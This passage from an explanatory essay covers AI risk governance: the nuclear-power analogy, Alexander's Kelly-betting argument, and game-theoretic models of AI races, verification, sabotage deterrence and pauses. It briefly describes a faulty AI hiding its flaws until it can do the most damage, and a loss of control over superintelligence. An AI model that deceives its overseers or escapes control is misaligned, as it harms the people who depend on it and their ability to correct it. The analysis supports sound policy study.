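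The better the rules for a dangerous technology work, the less a period without disaster shows about whether they were necessary. Suppose someone has equal confidence in two beliefs: that the technology has a 50% chance of causing a disaster without special rules, and that it has a 1% chance. If the rules prevent four fifths of disasters, the chances fall to 10% and 0.2%. If no disaster then happens, that person should still give the more alarming belief a probability of 47%, because no disaster was almost as likely under that belief as under the other. Without rules, the same quiet period would have lowered that probability to 34%. With perfect rules, it would have stayed at 50%.

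A forecast can also affect whether it comes true. If enough people believe a warning, they may prevent the disaster, which makes the warning look wrong. Kennedy's warning about the spread of nuclear weapons would seem alarmist to someone who knew only how many states have them today. Fear of a danger can also help bring it about, as when fear of a German bomb led the United States to build one.

The choice of cases also biases the comparison toward the conclusion that people worry too much. The table includes only technologies that somebody feared early on, so it can contain false alarms but no disaster that took everyone by surprise. One such disaster was the damage to the ozone layer from refrigerants that came into use as a safe replacement for toxic ones.

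People can learn more about the default outcome when rules change or differ between places. The best evidence on recombinant DNA came after regulators relaxed the precautions in steps. Lifting a rule can also reveal harm the rule caused. American export controls led designers to include deliberately weak encryption in technical standards. Vermeer reports that this practice contributed to flaws that came to light as late as 2023 in a radio standard that public safety organisations use.

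This way of learning works only if failures stay small, so it cannot be used for a virus that might cause a pandemic. For AI, the usefulness of such experiments depends on whether a small failure would come before a large one, which is already in dispute.

### Aaronson, Alexander and the Kelly bet

The best-known argument that applies these cases to AI is about nuclear power. In *Should GPT exist?*, a February 2023 blog post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s "felt absolutely sure" they were right. In his view, they made reactors so slow and expensive to build that the world burned more fossil fuel, which caused the climate crisis they would have wanted to avoid. Aaronson, who was then working on AI safety at OpenAI, drew a lesson for people who wanted to shut down AI: "Until we learn more, we should hold our fire."

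Aaronson, who did not claim that AI was safe, would accept perhaps a 2% chance of existential catastrophe in exchange for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this limit his "Faust parameter". The median AI researcher in the largest survey gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If Aaronson accepted that figure, then by his own limit he should favor stopping, unless AI's other benefits justified the extra risk.

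His history is partly right. Closing working reactors in Germany and Japan probably cost many lives, but safety rules were only one cause of high building costs in the United States. One of his readers suggested that the activists must have expected oil to run out soon, in which case they could hardly have foreseen decades of extra fossil fuel use. Nuclear power's promoters were just as confident. Lewis Strauss promised electricity too cheap to meter, and according to Vermeer, the Atoms for Peace programme probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons. So the episode is a good reason to distrust certainty about a new technology, including certainty that it will turn out well.

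The blogger Scott Alexander replied the following month in Astral Codex Ten's *Kelly Bets On Civilization*. He agreed with Aaronson about nuclear power and added that excessive caution had also held up medical research and housing. He objected to the reference class, the set of past cases used to judge how likely an outcome is in a new case. Most new technologies have turned out well, but he argued that AI differs from them because a faulty AI could pretend to work until the moment when it could do the most damage. He compared this to Osama bin Laden opening a supervirus laboratory, which people could reasonably fear because of who ran it and what it made, even if fears of progress are usually exaggerated.

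Alexander saw that this reply is weak because opponents of every technology argue that theirs is different. He therefore relied more on an argument from gambling.

A gambler has $1,000 and can bet once a day on a coin flip that either doubles her stake or loses it. She guesses right 75% of the time. Each dollar she stakes returns $1.50 on average, so she gets the highest average result by staking everything every time. After five bets she has about $7,600 on average, but this average comes from a 24% chance of having $32,000 and a 76% chance of having nothing (1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76).

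The Kelly criterion tells her to stake whatever fraction of her money makes it grow fastest in the long run. If she stakes a fraction *f* each time and wins with probability *p*, her money is multiplied by 1 + *f* after a win and by 1 − *f* after a loss. Its long-run growth rate per bet is

*p* × ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) × ln(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. With *p* at 0.75, she should stake half. Her money then grows by about 14% per bet over a long series. If she stakes nine tenths, it shrinks by about 9% per bet, even though the odds are in her favour. If she stakes everything, she will sooner or later lose once and have nothing left to bet.

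Alexander concludes that nobody should bet everything at once, however good the odds. He considers science and technology excellent bets, and notes that society mostly recovered from leaded petrol and thalidomide. But pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means betting everything. Suppose society tries ten technologies, each with an even chance of going badly. If they are like nuclear power, a few people die in accidents and the rest live in safety and abundance. If they are like AI, society has one chance in 1,024 of surviving them all.

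That last number depends on the even odds, and people disagree about the size of the risk. The table shows the same calculation with two of the estimates from the dispute over AI.

| Risk of extinction from each technology | Chance of surviving ten |
|---|---|
| 50% (Alexander's illustration) | 0.1% |
| 5% (median AI researcher, for extinction or a similar loss) | 60% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters, for extinction by 2100) | 96% |

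Someone who shares the superforecasters' view could accept everything Alexander says about gambling and still want to build AI, because the argument shows that a risk of extinction deserves special treatment, not that AI poses a large one.

Kelly's rule is also meant for a long series of bets, each placed with what remains from the last. A society that builds superintelligence once is closer to a gambler making a single bet, for whom the long-run growth rate matters little. Alexander could answer that new technologies will keep coming, as in Bostrom's urn. A society that accepted a 5% risk of extinction each time would have only an 8% chance of surviving 50 such technologies. The rule is therefore a better argument against taking such risks repeatedly than against taking one of them.

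Taken literally, Kelly's formula also forbids too much, because it never allows the gambler to stake everything unless she is certain to win. Alexander accepts that every technology, including the first vaccination, has some risk of destroying the world, and he would find a world that never tried to create AI "pretty depressing". He therefore needs a threshold below which the risk is acceptable, and the formula does not provide one. The gambler can also keep her money safe by not betting, whereas a society without AI still faces pandemics and nuclear war.

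Alexander's reply does work against the comparison with nuclear power. People who were too cautious about reactors can still build them later, although the lives already lost to air pollution are gone. Nobody could correct a mistake that ended in extinction. Many examples of technologies with survivable failures may show that people are often too cautious, but not how much caution is right when a failure would be final. The betting argument is also a reason to look for ways to risk less, such as adopting AI first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm.

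### What survives of the nuclear analogy

Most researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology want lessons about governance, not a forecast. In 2025, Hatz reviewed 43 such works and grouped them by subject: the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Most of the researchers knew that AI differs greatly from nuclear weapons. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts for analyzing rivalry, shows which policies failed, and makes ambitious proposals seem worth discussing. For instance, some researchers have adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other from seeking superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the attempt.

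Hatz is right that a comparison can help without a close match. But new concepts and bold proposals are not evidence that a policy will work, and a past failure is a warning only if whatever caused it is also present in the new case. For example, a plan that required China to reveal its secrets long before the United States gave anything up would probably fail for the same reason as Baruch's. The 1946 planners' faith in denatured fuel offers no such direct lesson, because they were mistaken about the physics of reactor fuel.

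Several critics object that inspectors would have nothing suitable to count in AI. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank (NIPP, 2026), calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that a treaty can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that countries compete over the industrial base behind it. In his paper for the Federation of American Scientists, Panda notes that the IAEA can use physics to say roughly how much plutonium makes a bomb, but nobody can say how much computing power makes a dangerous AI system, because the data and training methods matter too. Private companies also make and own most of the chips, whereas states have always controlled the material in weapons programmes.

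AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) adds that smugglers have already taken advanced chips into China and that better algorithms reduce the need for them. It also argues that even a crude old bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. It concedes that superintelligence, which worries the pessimists most, might change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage.

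Civilian and military uses are easier to tell apart in nuclear technology than in AI, though the difference is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest. They see a clear line between peaceful and military nuclear work and none in AI, where a system that helps chemists find drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. The long dispute over Iran's enrichment plants shows that the nuclear line can be blurry too. Still, an inspector can measure how far someone has enriched uranium, and nobody has a comparable test for an AI model.

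Other critics worry about the policies the comparison encourages. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, objects to describing AI development as a new Manhattan Project, as the American energy secretary did in 2025. But she finds it useful to compare an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, with the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' meeting of more than 60 specialists also disliked the Manhattan Project comparison, because the government is not the main builder of AI and cannot control it through secrecy. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns that equating AI with a sudden nuclear attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. It prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, the long cooling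 that smoke from burning cities might cause.

The evidence on verification is more encouraging. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system for each of three types of nuclear treaty, though weaker earlier systems had failed badly. Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, thinks that with enough preparation, inspectors could handle the main foreseeable problems in checking AI projects. This conclusion covers only projects large enough to need many chips. Anyone can copy a trained model once its developer has released it, which isn't possible with uranium.

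The most reliable inferences are about how people and governments behave. Controls work better on objects that inspectors can find than on knowledge, as uranium and encryption both show. Verification takes years to develop, so *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) advises starting the technical work even while an agreement seems unlikely. Countries that give up a technology will want something in return, as they did under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Panda expects an equivalent offer for AI to be hard to find. He also attributes some of the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, including the Cuban missile crisis, to misperception and poor communication more than to the weapons themselves. If the same is true of AI, a well-designed model could still be dangerous when a careless organisation uses it.

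The case for copying a whole institution is much weaker. An "IAEA for AI" would lack the measurable material that the IAEA's audits depend on. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) consider governing AI within each country more urgent than designing international bodies.

The comparison does not support a forecast of how AI will turn out. Nuclear war has not destroyed civilisation, and reactors have killed far fewer people than coal, but governments controlled both nuclear weapons and reactors closely. Neither technology has aims of its own, whereas much of the dispute about AI's default outcome is about what aims an AI system will have.

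## How disagreement about the default affects cooperation

Evidence from earlier technologies cannot settle how AI will turn out by default, so governments and companies have to deal with rivals who expect different outcomes. Even if everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, a side that sees little danger may refuse to slow down, and a rival that sees great danger may then feel that it has to keep up.

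### A game with two players

Suppose two rivals are developing a dangerous technology and each can race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a benefit of 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both race, each gets 5. If one or both race, there is a probability *p* of a catastrophe, in which case both get 0 instead. The table gives one side's expected payoff.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
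|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 2(1 − *p*) |
| Race | 10(1 − *p*) | 5(1 − *p*) |

If the rival races, racing is always better, because 5 is more than 2 and the risk is the same either way. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when 10(1 − *p*) is more than 6, which means *p* is below 0.4.

When *p* is below 0.4, the sides are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Above 0.4, they are in an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint too. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are then both stable outcomes. At a *p* of 0.5, a side should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to do so. At 0.7, that threshold falls to 23%.

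The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, warns that expectations about a rival can be self-fulfilling. People who assume that their rival will race will race themselves, which gives the rival a reason to race too.

The dividing line of 0.4 depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with the prize. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay, gives a simple rule:

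dividing line = *W* / (*W* + *D*),

where *W* is how much better it is to win alone than for both sides to hold back, and *D* is how much worse a catastrophe is. In the game above, *W* is 4 and *D* is 6. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the line falls to 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, to 1%. The essay argues that the heads of the leading Western AI companies take the risk seriously enough for cooperation to make sense by their own lights. Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put it at 10% or more. A reader replied that a leader who hopes superintelligence will save him from dying of old age might value winning far more than the essay assumes, which would raise the line again.

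*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar result in a model of two countries. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks, the countries tend to speed up. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Both countries in the model have the same information and beliefs, so it leaves out the disagreement that makes AI hard to govern.

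### When one side doubts the danger

Now suppose that an optimistic side thinks *p* is 0.1 and a cautious side thinks it is 0.7.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic side holds back | 6 | 1.8 |
| Optimistic side races | 9 | 4.5 |
| Cautious side holds back | 6 | 0.6 |
| Cautious side races | 3 | 1.5 |

The optimistic side races whatever the other side does. The cautious side would hold back if its rival were also cautious, but once the other side races, it expects a payoff of 1.5 from racing and only 0.6 from holding back. One optimistic side is therefore enough to make both race. If the cautious side is right about the risk, they now face a 70% chance of catastrophe.

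The optimistic side also does poorly by its own estimate, expecting 4.5 from the race compared with 6 from mutual restraint. It therefore has a reason to accept an agreement that binds both sides, even though it would break an unenforceable promise. This is the most hopeful feature of the game, but it depends on the numbers. If the optimistic side expected to win most races and valued a two-sided race at 7 instead of 5, it would expect 6.3 from racing and would reject the agreement. Carlsmith describes such an actor, who does not believe in the danger and would not want everyone to slow down. He considers this worse than a prisoner's dilemma because no outcome exists that both sides prefer to the race.

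Rivals can also disagree about who is more careful. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a country believes the chance of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. It should race if the rival is racing, since that lowers the risk by 10 points and gives it a better position if all goes well. But if the rival is willing to wait, racing adds 40 points to the risk. Both countries can easily believe they are the safer one, and each then sees its own racing as a way to reduce the risk.

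### When a second racer adds to the danger

The game so far assumes that two racers are no more dangerous than one. This is reasonable if only the winner's technology matters, but two laboratories working on the same dangerous virus could each have an accident. If each racer independently causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, the probability of a catastrophe with two racers is 1 − (1 − *p*)². Joining a race is then worth 5(1 − *p*)² and staying out is worth 2(1 − *p*), so joining is better only if *p* is below 0.6. Above 0.6, a side should hold back whatever its rival does.

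This changes the cautious side's choice. At a *p* of 0.7, a second racer would raise the risk from 70% to 91%. The cautious side would get 0.45 from joining the race and 0.6 from staying out, so it stays out and the optimistic side races alone.

The cautious side has made the world safer by its own estimate, but it has lost its bargaining power because the optimistic side now expects 9 from racing alone and has no reason to settle for 6. A country may therefore find it harder to stop a race if others know it fears the technology too much to join.

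### The unilateralist's curse

When many actors can each go ahead with a risky technology, one honest mistake can be enough to cause harm, even without rivalry. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers groups whose members all want what is best for everyone, and in which any member alone can take a step that affects everyone. Whether the step is taken therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate of the step's value, which is usually too high.

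Suppose the step is in fact harmful, and each of *N* actors has a probability *m* of misjudging it as good. The chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*.

If five actors each have an independent 10% chance of misjudging, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. With twenty actors, it is about 88%. Bostrom and his co-authors give the example of Thomas Austin, who released a few imported rabbits on his land in Australia in 1859. Many other people could have released rabbits before him. His rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

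*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 research programmes in 37 countries that aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. Several of the groups running them dismissed safety concerns. If all 72 could build a dangerous system and each had a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, at least one would almost certainly build it. Few have anywhere near enough chips to do so, which is a good reason for governments to care who gets them.

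The formula also assumes that actors make mistakes independently. But laboratories that read the same papers and hire the same people will often be wrong together. If all five always reach the same judgement, the chance of a mistake is 10% again.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the unilateralist's curse. Actors can pool what they know. Each actor can also correct for the curse independently by asking whether they would still go ahead if they knew that everyone else had decided against it. In one version of the model, an actor who is the only one able to act should do so whenever the estimated benefit is above zero, but one who knows that three others could also act should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero. Actors can also vote. If five actors each have a 10% chance of misjudging and follow the majority, the chance of a wrong decision falls from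 41% to about 0.9%.

It is not obvious who should vote. People who think a technology is harmful may never learn to build it, so a vote among those who can build it will favour optimists. A majority of three companies could also approve something that nearly everyone else opposes.

The unilateralist's curse can also block good steps. If a useful treaty needs five countries to ratify it and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, it fails 41% of the time. Requiring everyone's consent therefore protects against one reckless member but also gives every member a veto.

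The best objection is that mavericks have done a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. A forum post called *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action more generally. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be easier to remember, and that people in the past were often too deferential, so the curse may have brought them closer to the right amount of independence. The objection is weaker where a mistake could kill everyone.

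### What racers know about each other

The unilateralist's curse involves no competition. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that do compete and can get ahead by being careless. The model works as follows:

1. Each team has a level of ability, drawn at random between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1.
2. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins the race.
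3. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster.
4. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The number *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

A large μ means ability matters more than cutting corners. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from the model's formulas.

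| | Teams know nobody's ability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More rivals and more enmity between them make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so does teams' knowledge of each other's progress. If two teams know they are almost level, the leader has to cut safety precautions to stay ahead. If nobody knows who is ahead, cutting precautions adds the same danger but the reward is less certain, so teams do it less.

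Rivals may still have reason to share some information. In the model, the harmful knowledge is about ability, and everyone already agrees on how safety affects the chance of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that some secrecy would make it harder to build the trust that lowers enmity. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2024) have since studied how information affects risk in international technology races. Abraham and colleagues cite this work as evidence that changing what rivals know can also promote cooperation.

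*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause work on superintelligence or race with a 15% risk of losing control. If the states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is little doubt that the technology is possible, both states race when the harm from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, where each prefers to pause only if the other does. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses regardless of what the other does.

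The result is different when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. If a catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, the leader pauses and only the laggard races. The leader has enough of an advantage to be careful, while the laggard sees carelessness as its only chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues assume that both states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and leave differing beliefs to later work. A difference in position can thus damage cooperation in the same way as a difference in belief, and a laggard that also doubted the danger would be even harder to restrain.

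*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this. People in the experiment chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, without knowing which round would be the last. They took more risks when they were behind.

### Experiments with a hidden threshold

People may agree that a catastrophe is possible but not know how far they can go before it happens. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested the effect of this uncertainty in *Climate Negotiations Under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012). They put 400 students into groups of ten and gave each student 20 chips to keep or contribute. Ten chips cost €0.10 each to contribute and the other ten cost €1 each. Each member received €0.05 for every chip the group contributed. If the group contributed too few chips, every member lost €15. Members could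 propose targets and pledge contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

In the first version, the students knew that the group needed 150 chips. In the second, they knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be from €10 to €20. In the third, they knew the loss but not the threshold, which could be from 100 to 200 chips. In the fourth, they knew neither.

Most groups avoided the loss when they knew the threshold, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. When groups did not know the threshold, they usually contributed far too little.

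If a group is one chip short of a known threshold, a member who pays €1 for that chip saves €15. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. The €1 chip is then worth €0.20 to the member who buys it (€0.15 from the lower risk plus the €0.05 return), but €2 to the group. Uncertainty about the threshold thus turns something like an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, even though all members have the same beliefs.

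In a second paper, *Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg narrowed the range. Groups often cooperated well when the uncertainty was small, but behaviour changed sharply once the uncertainty passed a certain level. With the payoffs of the first experiment, that level is a range of about 16 chips, for example from 142 to 158. Somewhat better science might therefore change nothing until it narrows the range below such a level.

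These results apply only partly to AI. They suggest that people who want restraint should spend less effort describing how terrible a catastrophe would be and more effort finding out where the danger begins. For AI, there is no agreed scale on which to mark a threshold, so the uncertainty is closer to the wide range than to the narrow one.

But the students all believed the experimenters about the loss, and none of them could gain power over the others by getting ahead. A group could also succeed with one free rider if the other members gave more, while a single careless AI developer might cause a disaster. These differences probably make cooperation look easier than it is. However, the students could not inspect and punish each other as governments can, which makes cooperation look harder.

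### Shared evidence

Evidence could reduce the disagreement. In the two-player game, the optimistic side puts the probability that racing leads to catastrophe at 10%, and it would hold back alongside a cautious rival only if that estimate rose above 40%. By Bayes' rule, this takes evidence more than six times as likely to appear if racing leads to catastrophe as if it does not.

Amodei thought in early 2025 that nobody had such evidence. He told ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, that the arguments were good enough to worry him but nowhere near good enough to make two competing superpowers give up the technology or pause. He said developing that evidence should be the "number one task" of people who wanted a pause. By September 2026 he had seen enough to call for a slowdown himself, but others who knew of the same incidents had not changed their minds.

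Disagreements often survive a thorough exchange of facts, as Bostrom and colleagues accept and as happened in the eight-week debate about AI. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start with the same beliefs cannot go on disagreeing once each knows what the other has concluded and each knows that the other knows. His result doesn't rule out lasting disagreement in practice because real people start with different beliefs.

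A warning can also make a race worse. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that finds a dangerous ability in its own system and can publish proof of it. The proof lets other people protect themselves. But advanced systems are more likely to have dangerous abilities, so a rival can also infer that the laboratory may be further ahead than it seemed. The rival may then speed up even if it believes the warning.

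Ding's example is Anthropic's announcement about the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview. Sam Altman of OpenAI called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding concedes that the public record does not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's plans. The announcement also included direct evidence of the model's performance, which the theory leaves out.

In the model, the most advanced laboratories stay silent about dangers more often because they have the most to lose if a rival speeds up. Rewarding laboratories for reporting dangers produces more warnings but can also make a rival more likely to speed up in response to each one. Over a wide range, doubling the total reward doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that a rival responds to each one, so these responses become four times as common. Adding a confidential channel for some reports makes rivals respond less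 often to the public ones.

Ding does not conclude that laboratories should withhold warnings. If a laboratory gains nothing from a warning except a lower risk of an accident that would also hurt it, its willingness to publish is a sign that the warning's protection outweighs the harm of a faster race. If it also receives outside rewards for publishing, its willingness is no longer a reliable sign of this. The practical lesson is to share proof of danger widely and details of progress narrowly, as far as the two can be separated.

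### Verification and conditional promises

Verification helps with mistrust, but not with disagreement about the risk of catastrophe. If both sides put that risk above 0.4, each will hold back once it can see that the other is doing so. But if one side puts it at 0.1, that side will race anyway, and inspections will only confirm this.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the United States and China should both see themselves as in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back if it is confident the other will too. People who want America to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, racing is also dangerous, because a rival has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower would also be extremely dangerous if its makers lost control of it, and whoever did control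 it could overthrow democracy at home.

They conclude that verification need not be perfect. In their illustration, a state gets 10 if both states hold back, 1 if both race, 2 if it races alone and 0 if only its rival races. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same.

This is a good answer to someone who accepts both the military advantage and the dangers, but not to a government that expects the advantage and trusts its own engineers to keep control. Katzke and Futerman themselves show how easily such a government can convince itself to race. Suppose it sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own system and a 20% chance that its rival will build one if it doesn't. If it considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will build first.

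Verification may also expose military secrets to inspectors when they check that a data centre is not training a forbidden model. Katzke and Futerman think this risk is manageable for superintelligence, because a superintelligence project would be large enough to stand out from ordinary uses of AI, and states could keep it away from their military computers. They think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

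Carlsmith is more worried about research that needs little hardware. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow this progress, but AI that helps with research could speed it up. Carlsmith therefore thinks limits on computing power could hold for a few years but doubts they could for decades. Monitoring researchers closely enough to prevent secret research would take surveillance that he finds frightening in itself.

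Promises that depend on the other side's behaviour can do more than verification alone, because they can restrain even an optimist. Suppose the cautious side promises to hold back as long as the optimistic side does, and to race if it sees the other racing. If the cautious side can notice and catch up in time, the optimistic side can no longer race alone. It must choose between 6 from mutual restraint and 4.5 from a two-sided race, so it holds back. The promise works as long as the optimistic side thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that it could race alone without the cautious side catching up in time.

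The cautious side's promise to join a race if the other side starts one also has to be believable. It is believable in the basic game, because the cautious side would be better off joining a race that had started. If a second racer adds enough danger, the cautious side would rather stay out, and the optimistic side can race without expecting it to follow. Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises alone could change what states do when their survival is at stake. The AI companies that offered in 2026 to slow down if others did faced a smaller version of this problem, since nobody had agreed on what would count as the others slowing down.

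### Penalties, rewards and sabotage

A large enough penalty deters even people who never come to believe in the danger. In the game, the optimistic side expects 9 from racing alone and 6 if both sides hold back, so any certain penalty above 3 deters it from racing when its rival holds back. If inspectors catch only half of all violations, the penalty has to be above 6. If detection is certain but nobody could collect the penalty after a catastrophe, it has to be above about 3.3. Deterring a side that sees no risk at all takes a certain penalty above 4.

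Rewards can have the same effect. The cautious side values mutual restraint at 6 and a two-sided race at 1.5. If it paid the optimistic side 3.1 to hold back, it would keep 2.9, which is still better than racing. The disagreement makes this bargain possible, because the cautious side values restraint so much more than the optimistic side does. But because the side that seems less afraid gets paid, rivals also have a reason to pretend to be unconcerned.

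Within a country, the state can impose penalties. Amodei told ChinaTalk that American companies can at least "all be brought under the same law", whereas no authority has power over both the United States and China. Carlsmith also thinks domestic regulation is much more promising than an international agreement. He would require AI companies to make a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial aircraft, and have a neutral third party check it. This kind of review is harder between states, because a country that submits its safety case to an international body may reveal its best methods to staff from rival countries. The leading country would therefore have to trust the body to protect its advantage.

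States can still deter each other by threatening sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, introduced this idea as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals would begin with cyberattacks and attack data centres only as a last resort. In the game, if a sabotaged racer received a payoff of only 2, the optimistic side would hold back once it thought sabotage was more than about 43% likely to succeed. It would do so even if it didn't believe AI was dangerous, as long as it believed its rivals were willing to act.

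That is an advantage over evidence and persuasion, but the threat of sabotage could fail in several ways. Carlsmith finds such a system "dangerously unstable", partly because countries might learn to defend their projects. Katzke and Futerman list an attack on a rival's AI project as one way a race could lead to a great-power war. A state could also mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance and attack it. Sabotage therefore seems better suited to backing up an agreement that defines a violation than to replacing one.

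### Agreeing on when to stop waiting

Two sides that agree to pause may still disagree about when to resume. Carlsmith counts the lives that might be lost during a delay, plus a yearly risk of about 0.1% of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI. If safe superintelligence could prevent both, another year of delay is worth it only if it lowers the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to future generations.

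He thinks the first few years of a pause would easily meet this standard. Later years might not, once researchers had made the easiest improvements, and he criticises advocates who would wait for something close to proof. In his calculation, the speed of safety research matters as much as the size of the danger. A person who thinks the risk is 50% and will not fall has less reason to extend a pause than one who thinks it is 10% and falling by 2 percentage points a year.

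It may therefore help to agree on the conditions for resuming before the pause begins. Carlsmith favours limits that apply again at each new level of ability, with a known way to pass them, over a single pause of fixed length. Optimists can accept such a rule because they expect to pass soon, and pessimists because they expect nobody to pass for years. They would still have to agree on what counts as passing, which is easier while neither side knows whose system will be tested first.
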